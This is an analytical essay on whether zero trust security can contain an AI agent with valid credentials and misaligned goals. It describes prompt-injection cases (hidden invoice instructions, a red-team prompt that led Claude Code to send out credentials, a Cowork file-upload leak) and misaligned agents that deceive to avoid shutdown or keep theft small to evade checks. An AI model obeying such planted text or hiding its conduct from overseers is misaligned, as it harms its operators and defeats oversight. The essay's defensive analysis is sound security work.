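# Whether zero trust architecture can contain an AI agent with valid credentials and the wrong goals

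## How zero trust decides on a request, and what changes when an AI agent makes it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation doesn't grant people access just because of where they are on its network or who owns their machine. Software checks each request to read a file, query a database or move money against policy before allowing it. The requester may be a person or a program. Increasingly, it is an AI agent, meaning a language model in a software loop that lets it call tools and act with credentials someone has given it.

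Such checks are usually meant to stop an impostor who steals a password or plants malware on a laptop and then passes for an employee. An AI agent, by contrast, may hold genuine credentials, run on approved software and request only what policy allows, and still pursue a goal its operator never intended. How much the checks help against such an agent depends on what they check.

### From the perimeter to the single request

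Organisations used to focus mainly on guarding the edge of the network. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach a broad collection of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document on the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why this stopped working. An attacker who got past the edge could move freely from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. The edge had also become hard to define, because staff worked from home and on their own phones, and cloud providers held much of the data.

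The idea behind zero trust predates the term. The US Defense Department's "black core" strategy shifted protection from the network boundary to the individual transaction, and in 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on one static defence around a large network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying those ideas. Rose and colleagues concede that no design removes uncertainty entirely. The questions they want answered at the checkpoint show that they mean uncertainty about the requester and its circumstances: how confident the system is about the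 requester's identity for this request, whether that confidence justifies access to this resource, whether the device is in a proper state, and whether the time or location affects the decision.

They also set out seven tenets, as an ideal that a given organisation may not reach in full:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic that starts on its own premises.
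3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for a session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Policy settles access dynamically, from the state of the identity, the application and the machine, and sometimes from behaviour and surroundings as well.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its devices and software.
6. It authenticates and authorizes before access begins, and goes on re-evaluating trust while access lasts.
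7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses that information to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call the requester a "subject". Security engineers also say "principal", which is less confusing when the requester may be software. A principal's grant is the full set of actions it may currently take, and least privilege is the rule that the grant should contain only the actions required for the task.

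Most organisations run a mixture of old perimeter defences and new zero trust workflows. Rose and colleagues expect the two to coexist for an indefinite period as organisations migrate one business process at a time. An agent may therefore face strict checks at one system and hardly any at the next.

### One request, step by step

When an employee tries to open the personnel database from a company laptop, a small program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow it. Rose and colleagues divide this component into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. If the engine approves the request, the administrator issues whatever credential the session needs and configures the policy enforcement point, here a gateway directly in front of the database, to open a channel.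 If the engine denies the request, the gateway stays closed. Encrypted traffic then runs through an approved channel between the laptop and the gateway until the work ends, the session times out or a security alert leads the administrator to close the channel.

These components communicate over a control plane, which is logically separate from the data plane that carries ordinary work. Neither the laptop nor the database can address the policy engine directly. This separation matters a good deal if the requester might want to tamper with the decision.

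Checking can continue after a session starts. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 working examples built with 24 technology companies, and its reference design treats session management as a separate process. During a session, the decision point can refuse a particular request, end the session or require the principal to authenticate again. The organisation's own policy determines how often it does so, and on what evidence.

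The 2020 definition refers to decisions per request, but the third tenet refers to access per session, and Rose and colleagues accept that the evaluation behind a given transaction may have happened only "sometime recently". Two companies could therefore both claim zero trust in good faith, even if one checked an agent a thousand times a day and the other checked the same agent once each morning.

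If a system checks permissions too rarely, an attacker can exploit an old approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account details. The company approves the agent's permissions at start-up, and the system keeps reusing the stored approval. An attacker then compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent calls sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. Because the company has separated its systems poorly, the attacker also reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The seven tenets already forbid every fault in this scenario.

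Frequent checks are also limited by where the enforcement point sits. Rose and colleagues call the area beyond it the implicit trust zone. They compare it to the boarding area of an airport, where all the passengers and crew who have passed through security are trusted equally. The security checkpoint cannot apply any further policy to what happens there.

The remedy is to move the gate as close to the resource as possible, so that the zone behind it shrinks. A gateway in front of one database leaves a zone of one database. Older systems often cannot work with a gateway of their own, so the organisation puts one at the entrance to the whole data centre, and a principal that gets through may then see resources it has no right to use. Even the smallest zone leaves a gap, because once a principal has been allowed to read a record, the gate cannot control what the principal does with the contents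 until it sends another request.

### What goes into the decision

The policy engine decides whether to grant a request using what Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm. They sort its inputs into five groups. The access request specifies the resource and includes facts about the requesting software, such as its version and whether it is on the approved list. A database of principals holds identities, attributes and privileges, and in some designs a history of behaviour. Another database holds the known condition of each machine, which the engine compares with the condition it observes to determine the device posture. The people responsible for a resource set minimum requirements for access, such as multi-factor login or no connections from abroad. Threat intelligence feeds cover new malware and active attacks. The organisation may choose how much weight each source carries, or the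 weighting may be a vendor's secret.

Nearly all of this describes the requester, its machine and the state of the outside world. The version of the check that Borchert and colleagues describe also covers unusual access patterns, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether the request is warranted under "the organization's business process logic". This last item is the closest either publication comes to covering the purpose of a request. But someone has to write that logic down as rules before an engine can apply it. An engine could enforce a rule that every payment must match an open purchase order, but not a rule against paying for bad reasons, because an ordinary payment request has no field for the reason.

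Trust algorithms differ in how they combine their inputs. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm computes a level of confidence and compares it with a threshold. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x rates one source of information, each w is the weight the organisation has given that source, and the engine allows the request if s exceeds the threshold for the resource. With a sum of this sort, strong proof of identity can make up for a laptop that is behind on its patches, whereas under a list of criteria the missing patch alone would end the matter. A score also permits answers between yes and no. The engine might let a principal with middling confidence read a file and refuse to let it write.

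Trust algorithms also differ in whether they consider past behavior. A singular algorithm judges each request on its own. This is fast, but Rose and colleagues warn that it can miss an attack that stays within the principal's allowed role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent history, so it can react when, for example, a personnel clerk suddenly opens several times the usual number of records. To do this, the engine must store information about every principal, and the enforcement points must keep reporting what each one does. Designers can build either kind with or without scores. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure permits, and think those that also use scores offer the most dynamic and fine-grained control. They add that constantly asking people who are behaving normally for fresh proof makes a system hard to use.

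For an agent with a wrong goal, whether the algorithm uses earlier requests probably matters more than how it calculates each decision. Each request can look acceptable in isolation while the sequence or the total causes harm. A singular algorithm evaluates each request separately, so it tracks neither the sequence nor the total.

### An AI agent as the requester

An AI agent is a new kind of requester, but zero trust architecture does not have to change before one can make a request. Rose and colleagues counted applications and other non-human entities as subjects from the start. They also discussed AI software that helps administer a network, left open how it should authenticate itself, and worried that an attacker might trick it into doing something the attacker had no right to do.

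An agent built on a language model composes its requests as it runs, whereas a conventional program sends the requests its programmers wrote. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, and the model returns text that may name a tool and the values to pass to it. The software makes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), identifies this loop as a notable feature of the design because one task may involve many rounds of fetching tools and data. Each round can produce another access request, so one instruction from a person may lead to dozens of requests to the policy decision point, in an order nobody set in advance. Some agents also create sub-agents and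 give them parts of the job.

The model reaches the database only through the software around it, which presents a token, a digital pass that typically states what its holder may do and for how long. OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorization standard, specifies how systems issue and protect such tokens, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, relies on OAuth to authorize agents. In NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo complain that developers in many early deployments instead give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them, then leave those keys in configuration files and logs. They recommend tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and usable only by their proper holder.

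Many users give an agent their own password, which weakens every later check. The agent then impersonates them, so it can do whatever they can do, and the logs record its actions as theirs. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it, and receives some of that operator's rights. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to be "first-class entities" in this sense. A policy can treat the agent more strictly than its user, and an auditor can tell which of them sent a payment, only if the agent has its own identity. Engineers are also working on tokens that carry fewer rights each time one agent passes work to another.

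Even when delegation works well, someone has to decide how much to delegate. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and on how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, offers a summary of the responses and invites further comment on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's label for AI). The architecture is settled enough for companies to build, but the people who wrote much of it are still collecting views on how to apply it to agents.

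### Misaligned, hijacked or mistaken

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read 12,000 supplier records and send email, and it can make up to 300 payments a day of up to $5,000 each without anyone's approval. The company and figures are invented, but these permissions are ordinary for an agent that pays invoices, because it has to know who the suppliers are, write to them and move money.

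One morning the agent pays an invoice that the company does not owe. There are several ways this could have come about.

The agent may have misunderstood an instruction to clear the backlog before the end of the month, taking the backlog to include disputed invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate describes misread intent as a common risk when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined. A mistaken agent is trying to do what its operator wants, so a clearer instruction will usually correct it.

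An outsider may have hijacked the agent. The invoice contained a line of hidden text that gave any AI reading it a new bank account for the supplier. The directorate's guidance describes a similar case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers, and then approves payments and alters contracts without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a legitimate identity performed every action. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program with wide powers that serves someone who has fewer.

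Or the agent may be misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals that differ from what its developer or operator intended. For example, training may have rewarded it for closing invoices, so it now tries to close as many as it can, whether or not the company owes the money. Nobody has tampered with it, and it has not misunderstood anything, since it could describe the payment policy accurately if asked.

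The line between a mistake and misalignment is less clear than these definitions suggest. The directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. It classes this as goal misalignment, although the agent did what its instruction literally asked. The agent's response to correction is a useful test. If it restores the updates once it learns that the operator wanted them, it had misread the task, but if it knew all along and now looks for a less noticeable way to avoid reboots, its goal is the problem.

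Defenders have different advantages against each kind of failure. A hijack needs a way in, such as an email, a document or the output of a tool, and a defender can filter what comes through it. A mistake is usually visible, since an agent that believes it is doing its job has no reason to hide anything. With a misaligned agent, a defender may have neither advantage. The agent has the same goal in every session, whatever documents it reads, and the directorate notes that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, for instance by misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. Such an agent might keep its payments small and well spaced because it expects someone to check them.

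When an agent tries to pay an invoice that isn't owed, the payment system receives much the same request wherever the agent's goal came from, with a valid token, approved software and an amount under the limit. Experiments on hijacked agents therefore give some evidence about misaligned ones, as long as the defence works by restricting what the agent can do. A cap on payments limits both kinds of agent, but a filter that strips hidden instructions out of invoices does nothing about a goal the agent already had.

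### What it would mean to contain the agent

Whether zero trust can contain the accounts-payable agent depends on what one means by "contain", and the word covers at least three different achievements.

The most modest form of containment is to confine harm to the grant. The agent may misdirect supplier payments and leak supplier records, but it cannot open the payroll system or raise its own limits. A principal's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its current grant, and for this agent the payments alone come to $1.5 million a day. Rose and colleagues promise only roughly this much. They expect a sound architecture to keep a compromised account within its normal purview, but concede that an insider with valid credentials can still reach what the account allows.

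A finance director who asks whether the agent is under control probably also wants to know that it won't do harm with the access it has been granted. The organization can't withhold that access, because the agent needs the payment system to do its job. The policy decision point would therefore have to distinguish a proper payment from an improper one when both come from the same principal, on the same machine, for similar amounts. It can do so only if its inputs differ between the two.

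People also call an agent contained when someone detects the harm in progress and stops it before it grows large. Zero trust supports this through continuing evaluation of sessions, the contextual trust algorithm and the administrator's power to close a connection. Success then depends on how soon the harm is stopped. If an alarm sounds after 40 improper payments of the maximum size, the company has lost $200,000 and kept the other $1.3 million that the agent could have paid out that day. But a single email may be enough to send the supplier records out of the company, and revoking the agent's token afterwards does not bring them back.

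## The view that limiting access is enough, whatever the agent wants

Many security engineers think that confining an agent to the access it has been granted is enough, as long as that access is limited. On this view, a company can decide how much it could tolerate losing if its accounts-payable agent had the worst possible goals, then cut the agent's access until the possible loss falls below that amount. The company doesn't need to know the agent's actual goals, which an administrator can't check as routinely as a list of permissions.

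### Assuming the breach has already happened

Rose and colleagues tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already present and to treat their own environment as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. A zero trust design therefore can't rely on requesters to have good intentions, since some may be hostile. It already allows for a misaligned agent, which is another hostile requester.

An attacker somewhere on the network is different from an approved program that is itself the problem. Ross McKerchar explicitly extends the argument to the second case in *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Writing for Sophos, which sells security software, he tells companies to assume "breach of the LLM", meaning that they should plan as if someone has already compromised the language model inside the agent. He compares this to malware. About a decade ago, he writes, defenders stopped trying to prevent every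 malicious program from running and concentrated on limiting what such programs could reach once they ran. This approach doesn't require knowing what the malware's author wanted. McKerchar is mainly worried about hijacked agents, but the controls he recommends operate outside the model, so they should restrict a misaligned agent too.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the most forceful case for this view. Anthropic sells agents built on its Claude models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies can deploy agents safely. Its engineers distinguish the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. They say better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access, so they want to cap the damage directly. For example, if credentials never enter the sandbox, the closed-off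 environment where the agent runs, the agent can't leak them, whether the cause is a careless user, an outside attacker or the model's own behaviour.

An internal exercise in February 2026 helps explain why Anthropic puts limits on access ahead of the model's judgement. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of the prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to catch. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the hijacked agent's upload, however innocent the request looked.

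### A limit that doesn't depend on the goal

The argument is easy to write as an inequality. Let G be the agent's grant, and let S(G) be the set of all sequences of actions that the policy admits under that grant. Let H(s) be the harm that a sequence s does. Whatever sequence s the agent carries out has to belong to S(G), because the enforcement point blocks everything else. So

H(s) ≤ max { H(t) : t ∈ S(G) }.

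The right-hand side is the blast radius of the grant. The agent's goal affects which sequence it chooses, and so how much harm it does, but does not affect the maximum. An agent that wants to embezzle and an agent that wants to please its operator have the same blast radius if they have the same grant. Removing a permission can never increase the maximum, because every sequence that remains possible was possible before.

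The accounts-payable agent's broad role lets it misdirect up to $1.5 million a day. Suppose the company replaces that role with a grant for one batch of work. Someone in finance approves 40 invoices, fixes the payee for each one, and sets a total of $60,000. The agent can now misdirect at most $60,000, one twenty-fifth as much.

Cutting the number of payments from 300 to 40 while keeping the old limit of $5,000 each would reduce the exposure to $200,000. The limit on the total reduces it to $60,000. Fixing the payees doesn't change the figure, but it determines who can receive the money, and a company is more likely to recover an overpayment from a supplier it knows than from an account a thief has just opened.

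Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter article, passes on a useful test for any such restriction: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" The $5,000 limit on each payment only makes theft tedious. An agent that wants to take $60,000 has to make 12 payments, and tedium doesn't deter software. The $60,000 limit on total payments makes it impossible to take more than that under the grant. Enforcing this limit requires a contextual trust algorithm, since a singular one keeps no running count.

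The payment rules don't protect the 12,000 supplier records, which need their own limit, such as read access only to the records of suppliers on the approved invoices (at most 40). Losses from misuse of these records are often hard to estimate in dollars. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, suggests estimating a misaligned agent's blast radius by multiplying scope by severity, and considering whether the agent had access to one file or the whole organisation. This estimate is crude, but a company can make it before deploying anything.

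If p is the chance that the agent goes wrong while it holds a grant, the expected loss is at most p times the blast radius. Narrowing the grant to reduce the blast radius 25-fold therefore lowers that upper bound as much as making the agent 25 times less likely to go wrong. The company can check the reduction in blast radius by reading its own policy, but it would need some way of measuring p to check that the agent had become less likely to go wrong.

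Limiting access works only if the access controls enforce the policy, and a capable agent might attack those controls. Someone must also work out correctly what the policy allows, which is harder than it sounds. Anthropic got this wrong with Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs on the user's computer. The network rules let Cowork connect to Anthropic's servers, which it needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules didn't prevent this because every connection went to an approved address.

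Anthropic's engineers had thought of their list of approved addresses as a list of places. They now treat it as permission to do anything that anyone can do at those addresses, and they fixed the leak by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. The inequality had held throughout, but the engineers had calculated the maximum over too small a set of actions.

I expect such errors to matter more as agents improve, because Anthropic has observed that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

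The maximum damage that an agent's access permits doesn't depend on the agent's ability, but a company's estimate of it is less reliable when the agent can find sequences of actions that the company's engineers missed.

### Stopping movement from one system to the next

It would be hard to limit the damage an agent could do if it could use one permission to acquire others. This is a serious risk on a flat network, where machines can connect to one another freely, because the agent could move from one machine to another.

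Segmentation divides the network into small zones and controls access to each. In what Rose and colleagues call micro-segmentation, the organisation puts one resource, or a small group of related ones, on its own segment behind a firewall, switch or gateway that acts as the policy enforcement point. It can also enforce the policy with software installed on the machines. Rose and colleagues want administrators to be able to reconfigure these enforcement points quickly as threats and workflows change. Simpler firewalls can provide some of the protection, but they are costly to administer and slow to adapt.

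Suppose the accounts-payable agent exploits a flaw in the payment software to take control of its server, then tries to open the payroll database. The payroll gateway blocks the request because the policy gives neither the agent nor the payment server access. The agent has exceeded its permissions by taking over a server it was only supposed to send requests to, but it is still confined to that server's network segment.

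Engineers can apply the same idea inside a single computer. Rose and colleagues describe running each approved application in its own sandbox, with an enforcement point that rejects requests from any other program on the machine. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, which can access little beyond a folder the user has chosen. Anthropic explicitly designed this in case Claude at some point behaves in a misaligned way. Claude could ruin the folder's contents, but it couldn't reach the user's other files unless the user gave it more access.

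Segmentation helps less when an agent has legitimate access to two segments, because the agent itself connects them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives the example of an agent that can read a customer database and send email. Both permissions may be correct, and the agent can still email customer records out. The accounts-payable agent has this combination. The newsletter's remedy is "least agency", restricting what an agent can decide to do as well as what it can reach. For instance, the company might replace general access to the database with a few fixed queries, or let the agent send remittance notices from a template instead of writing its own emails.

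### Stolen accounts and malicious insiders

Rose and colleagues address the problem most directly in a short passage on stolen credentials and insider threats, which partly supports both sides. They say a compromised account should stay within "its normal purview or access patterns", because the system will keep refusing it any resource it is not authorized to use.

They then concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still use whatever access the organisation has granted the account. In their example, a human resources employee's credentials and company laptop would still open the employee database. They also expect attackers to respond by targeting the accounts with the most valuable access, and note that a thief may value an account with access to payments as highly as an administrator's. Multi-factor login may reduce the loss when someone steals an account,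 but it does little about a misaligned agent, because the agent is the rightful holder of its credentials.

People who favour limiting access don't usually dispute that an agent can misuse the access it has. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions, and McKerchar acknowledges that a sandboxed agent with secrets and an internet connection can still leak the secrets. When they call the approach sufficient, the most defensible reading is that the organisation has chosen to accept the remaining loss. This is a reasonable position for a company that can survive losing $60,000.

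The view that limiting access is enough becomes harder to defend when even the smallest useful grant is dangerous. Anthropic reports that it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier, because its developers get more done that way. Although Anthropic argues more strongly for containment than any other company, in April 2026 it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release with the containment available.

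### Existing controls or a new theory

Many practitioners argue that agents need familiar controls, properly applied, not a new theory of security. Microsoft, which sells both AI agents and the software to secure them, applies verification, least privilege and the assumption of breach to agents that are "overprivileged, manipulated, or misaligned", and says these principles aren't new. ON2IT, a zero trust vendor, recommends temporary, narrowly scoped grants, so that an agent's error can affect only the task at hand. The technology vendor WWT, in *Old Principles, New Battlefield*, considers segmentation the most important measure for agents.

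The journalist Craig Hale makes a similar argument in TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*. He wants companies to give each agent its own identity, a named owner, specific permissions and an expiry date, much as they already manage the accounts of employees who change jobs or leave. His main interviewee is Vinay Patel, security chief at Zendesk, which is also a vendor. Patel warns that without expiry dates or regular reviews, agents can become long-lived access routes that are harder to govern than human users.

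Trent (2026) writes in *Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents* that the failure is "almost never the model" but the identity, the permissions and the missing audit trail. He sensibly recommends separate permissions for reading and sending mail, human approval before an agent changes anything outside its own workspace, and hard limits on how often it can call a tool. However, he gives no data for his claim about failures. Even if he is right about the agents companies run today, most of those agents are well-meaning, so their record is little evidence of how the controls would perform against one that was trying to do harm.

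Government agencies have less commercial interest in the question, and they also favour existing methods. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the joint guidance from the six cyber agencies as advice to handle agents within established cybersecurity frameworks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) asks for strict privilege controls, monitoring and human oversight. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That is consistent with limiting the blast radius, since the worst outcome of a low-risk task is tolerable. It also suggests that the agencies would disapprove of giving an agent access to $1.5 million a day, however well the company had configured the gate.

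### Few organisations achieve least privilege

A practical objection is that most organisations don't limit access in the way the argument requires. *Three High-Impact Identity Strategies for Security Leaders in the Age of AI*, published by the professional association ISACA, reports that only 52% of surveyed organisations have fully deployed zero trust. Resilient Cyber, whose author spent years on zero trust projects in the US government, places most organisations between "Traditional" and "Initial", the bottom two of the four stages in the US government's maturity model. The two assessments are hard to reconcile unless some of the surveyed organisations define "fully" loosely.

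The figures for least privilege are worse. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* reports that CloudEagle, which sells access-management software, surveyed 1,000 chief information and security officers. Half of staff had excessive privileges, and only 5% of organisations actively enforced least privilege. Nearly half of the respondents admitted that former employees still had access, sometimes months after leaving. Veza, another vendor, analysed permissions directly and found that 38% of accounts were dormant.

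Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, produced with Cyera, examines how much of their access workers use. Both companies sell tools for managing access or data risk. They studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and found that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. In most applications, only about 4 in 100 workers did anything during that period, so the 4% figure largely reflects people who didn't use the application. Active workers used 17% of their permissions, which is probably the better comparison for an agent that works every day.

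Some of the other 83% may still be necessary, because a 90-day window can miss a permission that an accountant needs once a year to close the books. But Oso points out that its sample consists of companies that already invest in controlling access, so the average company may well be in a worse state. Microsoft (2021) had already found in risk assessments at more than 150 organisations that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions.

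Unused permissions matter more once an agent has them. A clerk who could export the entire customer file may never think of doing so, in which case the company's carelessness does no harm. The blast radius still includes that export, even if nobody has ever performed it. Oso reports that most companies let agents inherit human permissions by default. An agent that does so starts with every permission the person's account has accumulated over the years.

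Defenders of the view reply that this is a failure of deployment, not design. NIST and its partners built 19 working examples with commercially available technology, so organisations can buy these controls. Agents may even be easier to restrict than people, since they won't object to losing access they had in an earlier role. Oso recommends that a company give an agent a new account with no permissions, start it in read-only mode, and use its logs to decide what else it needs.

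This reply seems right as a defence of the design. The worst-case limit applies to the grant an organisation enforces, so an organisation that enforces a different grant hasn't refuted it. The reply is less reassuring to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent next month. Resilient Cyber attributes the slow progress to old systems, flat networks, tight budgets and internal politics, all of which remain when the new user is software.

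Some excess access may remain even with better administration. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, another vendor's analysis, explains that teams grant broad permissions at deployment because nobody knows exactly what the software will need, and then rarely cut them back. With conventional software, they could find out by watching it run for a while. An agent may need something different for each task, and McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because companies constrained their agents so tightly that the agents were useless. The $60,000 grant works because somebody could list the 40 invoices in advance. If the company instead asks the agent to find out why suppliers keep complaining about late payments, nobody can list the records and systems it will need until it has done part of the work.

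## The view that a misaligned agent passes every check

A $60,000 limit restricts how much money the accounts-payable agent can misdirect, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to misdirect it. Critics of relying on zero trust start from this limitation. They expect a misaligned agent to pass every check, because its identity and credentials are genuine, and then do harm with the access it has.

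The popular version of the argument comes from *Agentic AI breaks zero trust* by Herbert, a product manager at Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Herbert imagines an invoice agent that satisfies every control but also spawns sub-agents, gathers sensitive data and leaves tokens unsecured, all of which is found later in the logs. The example is weak because a stricter zero trust design would correct the unsecured tokens and unsupervised sub-agents.

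*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on shared scientific supercomputers, says the defender's toolkit "checks identity, but not intent". A hijacked agent on these systems has valid login tickets and legitimate file permissions, so it passes both authentication and authorization.

Oddly, they treat malicious agents as the easier case because existing checks already block them. Those checks do block an outsider's agent, but they don't block an agent that had the wrong goal from the start if the company itself chose it, enrolled it and put it to work.

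A zero trust decision relies on an authenticated identity, a sound device posture and a request that conforms to policy. The checks do verify these things, but defenders also infer from them that the requester will use its access as intended. That inference is usually reasonable for a person or an ordinary program, but much less so for a model.

### What a login proves

Authentication establishes that the requester holds a secret tied to a particular account. This is useful because of what else the company knows about the account's user. If the account belongs to Maria in accounts payable, the company knows that it interviewed her, has watched her work for six years, and can sack her or sue her. It can't sack or sue an ordinary program, but it can use the program's identity to find its code, which somebody wrote and somebody else can read.

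Some designs rely heavily on this inference. In what Rose and colleagues call enhanced identity governance, access depends mainly on the privileges attached to an identity, and the state of the device only adjusts the result.

An agent's identity links it to an account, an owner and a named model. An auditor needs this information to work out who sent a payment, but it predicts conduct poorly. The company may replace the model behind the account with a newer one while the account keeps its record of good behaviour. Even an unchanged model can behave differently under another name, which we wouldn't expect of a person. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although its weights, the numbers set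 by training that determine how it responds, were the same. They suspect that a different name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it.

### The approved model, running unaltered

In the NIST design, a monitoring system reports to the policy engine whether a machine runs a patched operating system, whether its approved software is intact, and whether it has unapproved software or known vulnerabilities. These are all checks for tampering or neglect. A defender can infer from a clean report that no outsider's code is controlling the machine, so its requests come from its user and from programs the organisation chose.

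Attestation gives the defender better evidence than the machine's own report. In a typical scheme, a security chip or a protected part of the processor records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The chip signs the list with a key that never leaves the chip, and a verifier compares the hashes with the values it expects.

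Engineers can extend this to an AI agent by hashing the model's weights, the software that runs the model, its standing instructions and its list of tools. If every hash matches, the verifier has strong evidence that the approved model is running unaltered. A mismatch would expose a cheaper model that a supplier had quietly substituted, or a copy that an attacker had retrained to leak records. A company that rents its model over the internet can't hash the weights itself, so it depends on the provider to attest to them.

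However, the expected hash comes from the model as it was when someone approved it. If training had already given the model a wrong goal, the approved weights contain that goal, and the verifier accepts them. It would raise an alarm if someone changed the weights, even to correct the goal.

So attestation still relies on whoever approved the model to have judged its goals correctly. Reviewers of conventional software can read the source code, and testers can work through its branches. They miss bugs and sometimes deliberate sabotage, but they can at least point to the line that does the damage. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its weights, so approval depends mostly on testing its behavior, and a model that does well on a test may still be unsafe elsewhere.

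Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented dilemmas that closely resembled one of Anthropic's misalignment tests. The models misbehaved less on the test but did not improve on broader measures that the training hadn't targeted. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A customer who approved Sonnet 4.5 because of its blackmail test results would have misjudged it, and attestation could still have correctly confirmed that the customer was running the approved model.

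Despite their title, Li and colleagues want to attest to what an agent does while it runs, rather than rely on this kind of attestation. Their approach is closer to behavioural monitoring.

### A request the policy allows

The policy check establishes that a request falls within the written rules. Rose and colleagues want those rules to follow from the organisation's defined roles and needs. If they do, a clerk's permitted request is probably proper, because the rules permit what her job requires and most clerks do their jobs. Where the rules don't cover something, she relies on ordinary knowledge. There may be no rule against paying her brother-in-law's firm twice for the same chairs, but she knows she shouldn't. For an ordinary program, the policy's author can look up which requests the code makes and allow only those.

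A misaligned model can pursue the wrong goal through any action its permissions allow. Whoever let the accounts-payable agent send email was probably thinking of remittance notices and queries about missing invoice numbers, but the same permission lets it tell a supplier which competitor has undercut it.

Authorised actions can combine to cause harm even when no single request is harmful. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a review of 116 papers, Chu (2026) lists this as a distinguishing feature of attacks on agents. Chu also describes threats that may never produce an identifiable attack, such as misalignment that emerges without anyone planting it. None of the benchmarks in the survey measured these threats or ones that build up over many sessions, so researchers have little idea how well existing defences cope with them.

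### Same actions, same decisions

The critics' argument has a simple formal core. Write the decision at step t as

dₜ = D(c, rₜ, hₜ, eₜ),

where c stands for the principal's credentials, rₜ for its request, hₜ for the history of earlier requests and decisions, and eₜ for the environment, including device posture. Now take a loyal agent and a misaligned one with the same credentials, in the same environment. If their first requests are identical, so are the first decisions. The two agents then reach the second step with identical histories, and if they again make the same request they again get the same answer. This continues until the step at which their requests first differ. The goal is not an input to D, and can affect a decision only by changing what the agent asks for.

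Even if a misaligned agent makes different requests from an aligned one, the policy engine may not detect the difference, since a payment the company owes can look the same as one it doesn't.

A long clean record helps less than one might expect. Let p be the probability, before any evidence, that the agent is misaligned, and q the probability that a misaligned agent would have kept its record clean so far. Assume that a loyal agent always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent with a clean record is misaligned is

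pq / (pq + 1 − p).

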